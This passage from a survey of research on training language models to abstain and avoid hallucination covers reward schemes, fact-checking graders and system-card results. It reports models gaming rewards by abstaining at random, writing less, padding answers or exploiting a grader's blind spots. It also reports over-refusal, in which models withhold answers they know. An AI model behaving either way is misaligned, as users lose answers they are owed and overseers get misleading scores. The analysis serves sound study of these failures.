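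Without documents, binary training made hallucination worse. The untrained model was right on 40.1% of questions, wrong on 44.5% and abstained on 15.4%. After binary training, it was right on 42.8%, wrong on 57.2% and never abstained. After three-way training, it was right on 38.7%, wrong on 16.3% and abstained on 45.0%.

The drop in right answers can be larger on unfamiliar questions. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions that Wei and colleagues did not use for training, the binary model with documents was right 26.1% of the time, wrong 73.7% and abstained 0.2%. The three-way model was right 15.0% of the time, wrong 15.9% and abstained 69.1%. The effect was smaller on a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over four benchmarks, its right answers went from 50.7% to 50.9%, its wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% and its abstentions from 20.7% to 28.1%.

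Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. In general, a model should answer when its confidence exceeds

$$\frac{r_{\text{abstain}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}}},$$

so each choice implies a threshold. With +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, Llama 3.1 8B gave these results on CRAG, in per cent:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
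|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

When the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0, most of the answers replaced by abstentions were wrong. Raising the reward again to +0.5 increased the abstention rate by 9.7 percentage points, of which 6.1 came from right answers. The formula predicts roughly this, because answers with a confidence between 50% and 75% are more often right than wrong.

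Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. However, they measure balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which also values abstention at 0. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the reward of +0.5 scores higher, at about 52 points to 49.

### Abstention in reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering also rarely abstain. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes two patterns behind these models' false answers. In one, the model finds no good evidence but guesses at the last moment. In the other, it finds the right answer but then reasons its way to a wrong one.

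Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned models on reasoning that GPT-4 had written. For questions the model could sometimes answer, the reasoning compared several candidates and confirmed the right one. For the others, it considered candidates, found too little evidence and ended with "I don't know". GRPO followed, with rewards of +1 for right answers, −0.5 for abstentions and −1 for errors, which imply a threshold of 25%. On 3,000 factual questions the results in per cent were:

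| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 28.1 | 71.7 | 0.2 |
| | Ordinary GRPO | 47.2 | 52.5 | 0.3 |
| | BARREL | 40.7 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 18.1 | 81.2 | 0.7 |
| | Ordinary GRPO | 28.7 | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| | BARREL | 28.3 | 25.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 42.0 | 57.6 | 0.4 |
| | Ordinary GRPO | 50.6 | 49.2 | 0.2 |
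| | BARREL | 50.5 | 19.6 | 29.9 |

On the two Qwen models, BARREL removed most of the errors that remained after ordinary GRPO, with almost no loss of right answers. On the Llama model, it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

Both stages seem to matter. When Yang and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as errors, the model almost stopped abstaining, even though fine-tuning had taught it to abstain. GRPO with a reward for abstaining was also not enough without fine-tuning, probably because the original models abstained too rarely for the reward to have much effect.

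The paper's headline result is a rise in "reliability" from 39.3% to about 61.5%. This score comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*. If *A* is the share of right answers and *a* the share of abstentions, it simplifies to

$$\text{reliability}=A+a(1-a).$$

A model can raise this score by abstaining at random. With 28% right answers and no abstentions, its reliability is 28%. If it abstains on a random half of the questions, its right answers fall to 14%, but its reliability rises to 39%. The separate rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are therefore better evidence of whether a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong. These rates also support BARREL, since random abstention would have removed far more right answers than BARREL did.

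### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied problems that are unanswerable because information is missing. In one example, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive numbers on a blackboard. The problem gives the average of the remaining numbers but not the list's starting number. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

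Shi and colleagues trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Right answers earned 1, and everything else, including abstaining, earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Any answer to these problems is wrong, so its rate of wrong answers rose from 70% to 92%. Abstention fell in all four models, a loss the researchers call the hallucination tax.

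They then had OpenAI's o3-mini make some training problems unanswerable, used these for 10% of the training set and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on them. The table compares training without and with these problems, in per cent:

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable maths | Abstained, unanswerable factual questions | Right, GSM8K | Right, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
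| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

For unanswerable questions, every response other than an abstention is an error. For the answerable tests, GSM8K and AMC 2023, Shi and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether wrong answers or needless abstentions replaced the lost correct answers. Some needless abstention would not be surprising, because a manual check found that only about 87% of o3-mini's altered problems were made correctly.

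The reward in this experiment does not train a model to abstain merely because it is unsure of its answer. "I don't know" earns 0 on an answerable problem, the same as a wrong answer. If a model gives probability *u* to a problem being unanswerable and *c* to its own answer being right, abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns *c*. A model that is 99% sure a problem has a solution, but has only a 5% chance of solving it, therefore earns more on average by guessing.

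The high abstention rates on factual questions come from questions with no known answer (one asks where all aliens are located), so they do not show whether the model would decline to guess a stranger's birthday. All the answerable questions were mathematical, so the experiment also does not show how often the model would refuse factual questions it could answer.

### Over-refusal and attempts to prevent it

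A model that abstains too often withholds answers it knows. Xu and colleagues met this problem in an early experiment with Llama 2 7B. They compared several methods on arithmetic problems like those used for training and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers they did not use in training. The results, in per cent, were:

| Method | Arithmetic: right | Wrong | Abstained | GSM8K: right | Wrong | Abstained |
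|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 24.6 | 73.8 | 1.6 |
| Cautious system prompt | 24.1 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 10.4 | 35.7 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 79.8 |
| PPO with +1, 0, −1 | 27.6 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 8.6 | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 | 17.0 | 40.4 | 42.6 |

The last method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), builds preference pairs from the model's own success rate. If all sampled answers to an arithmetic problem are right, the pair ranks answering above abstaining. If none are right, it ranks abstaining above a wrong answer. If only some are right, it ranks a right answer above a wrong one. A reward model is trained on these pairs and then used to train the language model with PPO. For GSM8K, the method used agreement between samples instead of known answers.

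RLKF made the model more selective about when it abstained. With the cautious prompt, Llama 2 abstained about equally often on all types of arithmetic problem, but after RLKF it abstained less on addition and more on multiplication and division. Even so, on both tests it gave fewer right answers than the model with no system prompt.

In this experiment, the +1, 0, −1 reward did little better than the cautious prompt, but it worked well in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, questions, graders and algorithms, so comparing them doesn't show which difference affected the results.

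Fine-tuning on "I don't know" transferred worst in both studies. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B this way on CRAG and tested it on GSM8K, where it got 2.4% of the problems right and 6.4% wrong, and abstained on 91.3%. Before fine-tuning, it had got 83.0% right and 16.3% wrong, and abstained on 0.7%. A model trained on the same factual questions using GRPO with the three-way reward got 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong, and abstained on 2.7%.

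Reinforcement learning can correct excessive abstention because abstaining has a negative advantage on questions the model usually gets right. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the fine-tuned model said it did not know who composed the opera *Turandot*, but after GRPO it correctly answered Puccini.

This correction depends on a grader that recognises right answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model grader with simple rules, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got the other 3.6% wrong, possibly because the rules rejected right answers with unexpected wording. If a grader accepts only a share *g* of right answers and no wrong ones, the +1, 0, −1 reward favours answering only when *c* × *g* exceeds one half. A grader that rejects more than half of right answers would make abstention the best policy even for a model that is always right.

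Labelling questions in advance as beyond the model's knowledge did not help. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and gave +1 for abstaining if none had been right. The trained model was right on 54.6% of questions, wrong on 21.9% and abstained on 23.5%, slightly worse than with the plain three-way reward. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model's knowledge changed during training. For long answers, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Refuse to Richness* that a reward that only punishes unsupported claims similarly trained models to include less in their answers.

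### Rewards for stated confidence

A fixed reward builds a single threshold into the model, but a medical service may need a higher one than a quiz game. Another option is to train the model to give a confidence with each answer and let the developer set the threshold later. According to Wei and colleagues, Damani, Puri and colleagues used the following reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025):

$$r=\mathbf 1_{\text{right}}-(s-\mathbf 1_{\text{right}})^2.$$

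Here *s* is the stated confidence, and the indicator is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *c* of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb E[r]=c^2-(s-c)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A model that is right 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. The first term, the indicator, favours the answer most likely to be right. Without it, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

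Wei and colleagues object that such a model always answers, so it may still state a false birthday with a confidence of 1%. The developer has to add a rule that replaces low-confidence answers with "I don't know". This rule works only if a given confidence means the same thing across different kinds of question, which is often not the case for models without such training. Xu and colleagues used arithmetic problems to set a threshold on Llama 2's output probabilities. On arithmetic, the model answered 37.7% of problems correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, and abstained on 17.7%. With the same threshold on GSM8K, it answered 23.7% correctly and 75.1% incorrectly, and abstained on only 1.2%.

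Filtering answers by the model's stated confidence can also fail. When Yang and colleagues did this with a GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B, 49.0% of the answers were right, 51.0% were wrong and only 0.1% became abstentions. Neither experiment used a model trained with a calibration reward, so the results show the problem such a reward is meant to solve but don't measure how well it works.

### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

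All these rewards score only the final answer, so a model can earn full marks even if its reasoning contains false statements. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured how often this happens when a small model answers questions about a passage. On news articles, a judge found that the passage supported 67.4% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. The researchers then wrote five new questions for each case, based on the unsupported sentences, and kept the hardest. The model gave unsupported answers to 59% of the selected questions, so the errors in its reasoning can also appear in its answers.

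Nie and colleagues used an automatic detector to check each sentence of the reasoning. If the final answer was right, supported sentences earned +1 and unsupported ones −1. When the detector found an unsupported sentence, the model also went back to the text before it and tried again, which gave training a direct comparison between the two continuations. Averaged over five sets of questions, the results were:

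| Training | Answers supported by the passage (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| Rewards for each sentence | 79.8 | 62.3 |

F1 measures how closely the answer's words match the correct answer. Neither measure counts abstentions separately, so the table doesn't show whether the model learned to decline questions that the passage doesn't answer. But the large gain in F1 shows that the improvement in support did not come from giving fewer useful answers, as it may have with ordinary GRPO.

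## Experiments with automated fact-checking of long answers

A biography may contain thirty claims, some true and some invented, so a grader can't mark it simply right or wrong, as it could a birthday. Automated fact-checkers therefore judge a long answer claim by claim. Developers then have to combine the verdicts into one training signal, and how they combine them largely determines whether the model becomes more accurate or just writes less.

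### From an answer to a score

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RLFH and includes the instructions for each step of the check. In one example, the question is which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. Suppose a model answers: "*Arthur's Magazine* probably came first. Arthur K. Watson founded it, possibly in 1923. *First for Women* began in 1989."

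The checker splits the answer into sentences and then extracts the atomic claims from each one. Going sentence by sentence gives smaller claims than splitting the whole answer at once, and it preserves the link between a claim and its sentence. For each claim the system retrieves passages from Wikipedia. Here they state that *Arthur's Magazine* ran from 1844 to 1846 with T. S. Arthur as its editor, and that *First for Women* started in 1989. A language model then compares each claim with the passages and picks one of five labels:

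| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Arthur's Magazine* came first | Hedged correct | True, stated with "probably" |
| It dates from 1923 | Hedged wrong | False, stated with "possibly" |
| Arthur K. Watson founded it | Vague | The passages name an editor but no founder |
| *First for Women* began in 1989 | Correct | The passages give the same year |

The next step is to combine the verdicts. Two obvious scores are the share of claims that the evidence supports and the number of such claims. The table compares them on this answer and three alternatives. The last column is a mixed score, the share plus 0.1 × ln(1 + number):

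| Answer | Supported claims | Share | Number | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer above | 2 of 4 | 50% | 2 | 0.61 |
| "*Arthur's Magazine* came first" and nothing else | 1 of 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.07 |
| Four supported claims | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 | 1.16 |
| The answer above plus six trivial truths | 8 of 10 | 80% | 8 | 1.02 |

Scoring by the share of supported claims gives the one-claim answer full marks, so a model can maximise its score by saying very little. Scoring by the number of supported claims favours the padded answer, which still contains the wrong date and the unsupported founder. The mixed score ranks all four answers sensibly, but adding six trivial truths to the third answer would raise its score again, from 1.16 to 1.24. Repeating a supported claim would have the same effect unless the checker removes duplicates.

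Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta built a reward of this kind for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). As Wang and colleagues describe it, the reward combines the precision of an answer's claims, the amount of supported detail, and a judge's view of whether the answer is better than a reference answer. The third part is there because the first two don't measure whether the answer addresses the question.

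Developers can turn any such score into preference pairs for DPO or use it directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Ranking whole answers and rewarding single claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues took the first route in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), an early demonstration that factuality training can do without human labels. Their method samples several answers per prompt and ranks them with an automatic score. Wen and colleagues later reran it on Llama 3.1 8B, in a supervised version and a DPO version, and compared both with RLFH. They used FActScore, a checking procedure from 2023, with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. On biographies, a kind of text that RLFH had not trained on, the results per answer were:

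| Model and training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 17.6 | 12.5 | 48.7% | 84% |
| Tian and colleagues' method, supervised | 5.7 | 4.0 | 54.1% | 99% |
| Tian and colleagues' method, DPO | 18.1 | 12.3 | 50.6% | 85% |
| RLFH | 17.3 | 11.0 | 55.8% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 20.9 | 23.1 | 46.7% | 73% |
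| RLFH | 17.5 | 15.5 | 52.3% | 59% |

The supervised version raised the share of true claims by more than five points, but its biographies were a third as long. Judged by that share alone, it looks nearly as good as RLFH, which kept almost all the true claims on Llama. On Qwen, RLFH removed a third of the false claims but also a sixth of the true ones, and the model declined many more prompts.

RLFH rewards each claim separately, much as Wu and colleagues had rewarded each sentence based on human labels. The reward for truth is the claim's label value multiplied by a value for its usefulness. For Llama, the label values are 0.2 for a correct claim, 0.1 for a hedged correct one, −1.8 for a vague one, −2.0 for a hedged wrong one and −2.2 for a wrong one. A claim stated without hedging therefore has to be about 92% likely to be true for this part of the reward to be positive on average. The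 values for Qwen imply a lower threshold, about 79%.

A model trained on these values alone would do best to say nothing that carries any risk. Each sentence therefore earns a second reward for information,

$$r_{\text{info}}=1.2\,\log\Big(1+\max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum_i g_i\big)\Big),$$

where *g_i* is the usefulness value of claim *i*. On Llama it runs from −0.1 for a useless claim to 1.2 for one that answers the question. Suppose the grader rates the four magazine claims 5, 4, 2 and 4 out of 5 for usefulness. The sentences then earn:

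| Sentence | Truth | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arthur's Magazine* probably came first | +0.12 | +0.95 | +1.07 |
| Arthur K. Watson founded it, possibly in 1923 | −3.08 | +1.15 | −1.93 |
| *First for Women* began in 1989 | +0.20 | +0.83 | +1.03 |

The three totals add up to about 0.2, so a single reward for the whole answer would slightly favour everything in it, including the invented founder. RLFH instead matches each claim to the words of its sentence and puts the truth reward on the claim's last token.

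The formula still rewards some padding. A true but useless sentence loses about 0.1 points, but a true sentence with one supplementary fact gains about 0.7 on Llama. Qwen's claims were more useful on average after training, so the model did not just switch to unimportant facts. However, every run included the information reward, so its separate effect is unknown.

Rewarding smaller units of an answer increased the share of claims that were true. For Llama, this share averaged 63.9% over three test sets before training. When Wen and colleagues trained it with one reward for the whole answer, the share rose to 64.7%, compared with 66.9% for a reward per sentence and 68.6% for a reward per claim. Qwen showed the same order with smaller gaps (65.1%, 65.5% and 66.8%), but the number of true claims in its answers fell as the units got smaller.

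In RLFH, the model in training splits its own answers into claims and judges them using Wikipedia passages, so the labels still contain outside information. Using other models as judges changed the length of the answers far more than their accuracy. With Qwen2.5 7B as judge, 57.1% of the claims in Llama's biographies were true, about the same as with self-judging, but each biography had only 6.8 true claims on average instead of 17.3.

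One strength of this experiment is that the test grader was a separate, much larger model. Compared with human annotations, its estimates of the share of true claims were about four points too high for two models and ten points too low for a third. RLFH's average gains of three to five points are believable, because a constant bias would cancel out when the same grader scores a model before and after training. However, the gains are not large relative to the grader's errors.

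### Correcting preferences with one label per answer

Splitting and checking claims is slow, and a simpler method labels each answer once, as factual or not. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, add such labels to ordinary preference pairs. If the preferred answer contains a hallucination and the rejected one does not, they swap the two. They also change the DPO loss to

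$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\lambda\,\Delta\,]\big),$$

where Δ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual after any swap, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 100, the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart for much longer. If β is 0.1, ordinary DPO gives a pair less than 1% of its maximum weight once the difference *s*(*y_w*) − *s*(*y_l*) reaches 50. Under the changed loss, the weight at that point is still 99%.

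The training set had 45,000 pairs, some with false answers made by having a language model insert two or three subtle errors into a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and graded the test answers from 0 to 10, with scores below 5 counted as hallucinations. On test prompts from the same source, the new method cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO cut it to 30.2%. Most of the reduction came from the changed loss, since swapping labels alone gave 28.0% and the new loss without swapping gave 15.0%. Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. The new method improved six and made Gemma 2 2B slightly worse, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

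These large gains mostly disappear on other prompts. On AlpacaEval, a general set of 805 instructions, the seven models' hallucination rates changed by between −2.0 and +1.3 points, with the largest increase for Qwen3-8B, from 1.7% to 3.0%. One reason may be that the judge's factuality score covers more than factual accuracy. In one published example, an answer that complied with a request to crack an agency's encryption got 1 out of 10 for factuality, while a refusal got 9. The labelling instructions also count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. Some of the improvement on the original test set may therefore come from better refusals and fuller answers, or from a closer fit to GPT-4o-mini's preferences.

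The best evidence that the model learned more than how to score well with the grader comes from TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice format needs no judge. Qwen2.5 14B chose the right answer 58.5% of the time after the new training, compared with 50.0% before it and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. However, this test doesn't involve long answers, and the experiment didn't measure answer length.

### Rewards for what an answer should contain

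A fact-checker can judge only what a model has written, so it doesn't penalize omissions. To detect them, Wang and colleagues used a rubric for each question, a checklist of up to 25 points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a rubric, and a third model merged the drafts. An answer that covers *r_c* of the *r_t* required points gets a coverage score of 0.8 × *r_c*/*r_t*. Optional points add up to 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required point. Each point counts once, so repeating a safe fact doesn't raise the score.

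They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 4,000 prompts with GRPO and changed only the reward. The "Support" reward in the table is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. "Meta-style" adds small terms to this for the number of supported sentences and for a judge's preference. "Meta-style" is stricter than Meta's own reward, which used precision, the share of claims that are supported. The last column shows how often another judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed competitor's.

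| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Meta-style | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, no training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
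| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Meta-style | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.4% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |

Rewarding support alone at least doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it made the DeepSeek model write much less. In early runs, the model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The penalty rules out the most trivial answers, but the model still wrote 8.6 factual sentences instead of 19.4.

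The Meta-style reward did not prevent this either, probably because its penalty for an error is much larger than its reward for extra detail. Going from 8.9 to 19.4 supported sentences adds only 0.1 × ln(20.4/9.9), or about 0.07, to the reward, while a single unsupported sentence removes the full point for support. If ten extra sentences carry more than a 7% risk of an error, the model therefore gets a higher expected reward by leaving them out. The combined reward gives support a weight of 0.5, coverage 0.4 and preference 0.1, so one unsupported sentence no longer outweighs everything else in a detailed answer.

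The all-or-nothing measure also makes longer answers look less accurate than they are. On FACTS Grounding, where a model answers from a document, one of the two judges rated 45.7% of the untrained Qwen's answers as fully supported. Those answers averaged 9.7 factual sentences, so if errors were independent, about 92% of the sentences would have been supported. Cutting the answers to 4.6 sentences would then raise the share of fully supported answers to 69% with no gain in accuracy. Training on support alone raised that share to 85.5%, so about three fifths of the improvement could have come from shorter answers.

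By the same estimate, about 97% of sentences had support both after training on support alone and after training on the combined reward. The combined reward produced 15.5 factual sentences per answer, more than three times as many as support alone. These figures are rough because errors tend to cluster in real answers, but on this test the rubric seems to have added content without making individual sentences less reliable.

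With Qwen, the rubric reward alone doubled the amount of text and left fewer than one answer in ten free of unsupported sentences. This reward gives credit for mentioning the points on a checklist but does not assess the rest of the answer. None of the rewards supplied missing knowledge either. In biographies written without documents, nearly every answer from either model still contained an unsupported sentence, apart from some very short answers by DeepSeek on which the two judges often disagreed.

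The judge used the same instructions in training and in the support and coverage tests, so part of those gains may reflect the judge's biases. The creative-writing test used a different judge and task, and the model trained with the combined reward still beat the untrained model in both model families.

### A grader that marks its own pupil

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards for factual support and writing quality with a gate instead of a weighted sum. A grader flags the passages in an answer that the source text does not support. An answer with no flagged passages earns 1 plus a reward for writing quality. Any other answer loses points in proportion to the share of its text that the grader flagged, and gets no reward for writing quality.

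Suppose writing quality is scored from 0 to 1. Under a simple average, a dull answer with nothing invented gets a reward of 0.5 and a brilliant one with a tenth of its text invented gets 0.45, so training barely favors the first. With the gate, the two answers get 1 and −0.1.

For Qwen3-4B, the results in per cent were:

| Training | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers from documents | Creative writing score | Hard general prompts |
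|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3 | 2.7 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both | 3.7 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 12.4 |

A model trained only for faithfulness quickly settled on short, cautious summaries, while one trained only for writing kept producing longer ones. HARPO's summaries grew longer at first, then levelled off after about 60 steps. HARPO also lowered hallucination rates and raised writing scores on four other Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

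The order of the training data matters as well as the gate. HARPO begins with mostly creative prompts and shifts towards faithfulness tasks. With the same two kinds of data in random order, the hallucination rate for summaries was 4.1%. In the reverse order it was 9.6%, higher than before training, although the creative score reached 34.3%. The data used last in training seems to have had the most influence. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

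A more serious weakness, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same grader supplied the rewards and measured the hallucination rates. On summaries with human labels, this grader found only 61% of those that contained a hallucination. Suppose 10 summaries in 100 contain one and the grader finds 6. If training removes exactly those 6, the measured rate drops to zero while 4 hallucinated summaries remain. More than 4 could remain, because a summary also earns the writing reward when the grader misses its hallucination. The drop from 7.3% to 1.1% shows that the model learned to write summaries in which the grader finds fewer hallucinations. A human check of the summaries would be needed to tell how much the true rate fell.

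### Getting the verdict to the right words

Even a correct verdict can do harm if training applies it to the wrong words. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces "1923" whenever the magazine answer as a whole scores above its group's average. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *FARCA* that correct and incorrect claims often occur together in a model's reasoning, even within a single step.

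In their method, GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and records which tokens each one came from. A smaller checker then scores how well the evidence supports each claim, on a scale converted to run from −1 to 1. Call this score *r*, and let *A* be the advantage of the whole response. The tokens of a claim receive

$$\bar A=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|,$$

where *w*, between 0 and 1, expresses how far to trust the verdict. To estimate it, the system deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the checker again. A verdict based on that sentence should change when it disappears. If it hardly changes, the checker was probably relying on something else, and *w* is low.

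Two claims from the magazine example illustrate this, with hypothetical scores and *A* = 1. The checker gives the date 1923 a score of −0.8, which rises to 0 when the sentence with the dates 1844–1846 is removed. This change of 0.8 makes *w* about 0.96 under the paper's settings, so the tokens of the false date receive −0.73 even though the response as a whole did well. For the founder, whom the evidence doesn't mention, the score rises only from −0.40 to −0.36. *w* is then 0.35, and the invented name still receives +0.50.

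The second case points to a limitation. If no evidence bears on a claim, deleting evidence cannot change the verdict, so the test treats verdicts of "no support" as unreliable. The method should therefore work better against claims that the evidence contradicts than against invented claims that are absent from the evidence.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics problems and on multi-step questions with Wikipedia passages. One model checked the claims during training, and another, GPT-4o, graded the tests. Qwen averaged 25.4% on four hallucination benchmarks, compared with 23.2% after ordinary GRPO on the same data. It averaged 24.4% when the researchers spread each verdict over its whole sentence, and the same when they instead trusted every verdict fully.

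Precise placement and the trust weights therefore each added about a point. The comparison with GRPO is less informative, because FARCA also beat GRPO by ten points on a mathematics test. Factual rewards can hardly explain that gain, so some other difference between the training runs may have contributed. The benchmarks mostly require short or multiple-choice answers, so they do not show how FARCA affects the length or detail of long answers.

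Step-level methods use coarser units but can exploit the order of the reasoning. Nie and colleagues' model went back to the text before an unsupported sentence and tried again. They show that this amounts to giving each part its own reward. If the original response earns *R* and the retry earns *R′*, the shared beginning receives the average of the two, the old continuation receives −(*R′* − *R*)/2 and the new continuation receives +(*R′* − *R*)/2. For example, if the original response earns −1 and the retry earns +1, the shared beginning receives 0, the old continuation −1 and the new continuation +1.

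Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, use no outside evidence. They had small Qwen3 models answer 2,500 questions, and a larger model located the false step in wrong answers. In nearly 70% of the hallucinations, the small model answered correctly when asked about the false fact in a separate question, which means it knew the fact but got it wrong during a long argument.

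This suggests that other attempts at the same problem can expose the error. For each step in a response, the model in training judges whether its other responses agree with the step, contradict it or do neither. Those with a correct final answer count for more. Steps with above-average agreement then get more of the credit if the response containing them did well and less of the blame if it did badly.

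For Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on the HaluEval benchmark was 48.0% before training, 51.1% after ordinary GRPO and 52.4% with this method. FSPO, an earlier method that checks each step for factual accuracy, reached 54.3%. Hu and colleagues saw a larger gain on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, from 26.7% with GRPO to 43.3% with this method. Agreement between attempts is probably more useful in mathematics, because a mathematical error is less likely to recur in the same form than a false fact the model has learned.

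## What is known from deployed models

Most of the training experiments used small models and tried to isolate the effect of one method. Released models are far larger, and developers describe their tests in system cards, documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's cards report large drops in hallucination since 2025, but they compare whole products, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from feedback.

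### Short factual questions

In April 2025 two new reasoning models did worse than an older one. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) tested them on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts, and on SimpleQA, about 4,000 short factual questions. That August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported SimpleQA again, with web search off. The results in per cent were:

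| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, April | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA, April | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |
| SimpleQA, August | o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| | gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers from the total. It equals the abstention rate if all the remaining responses were abstentions.

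On PersonQA, o3 was wrong twice as often as o1 but also right more often. OpenAI explained that o3 tends to make more claims, and said it needed more research to understand the cause. Consistent with this explanation, o3 answered another 29% of the questions, which added 12 percentage points of right answers and 17 of wrong ones. o3 therefore scores higher on accuracy alone, but o1 scores higher, by 31 to 26, if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

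Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA. OpenAI did not say in its account of the April tests which grader it used or whether search was enabled. The hallucination tests in the GPT-5 system card don't include PersonQA, so only SimpleQA results can be compared directly with those of later models. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking made only slightly fewer errors than o3.

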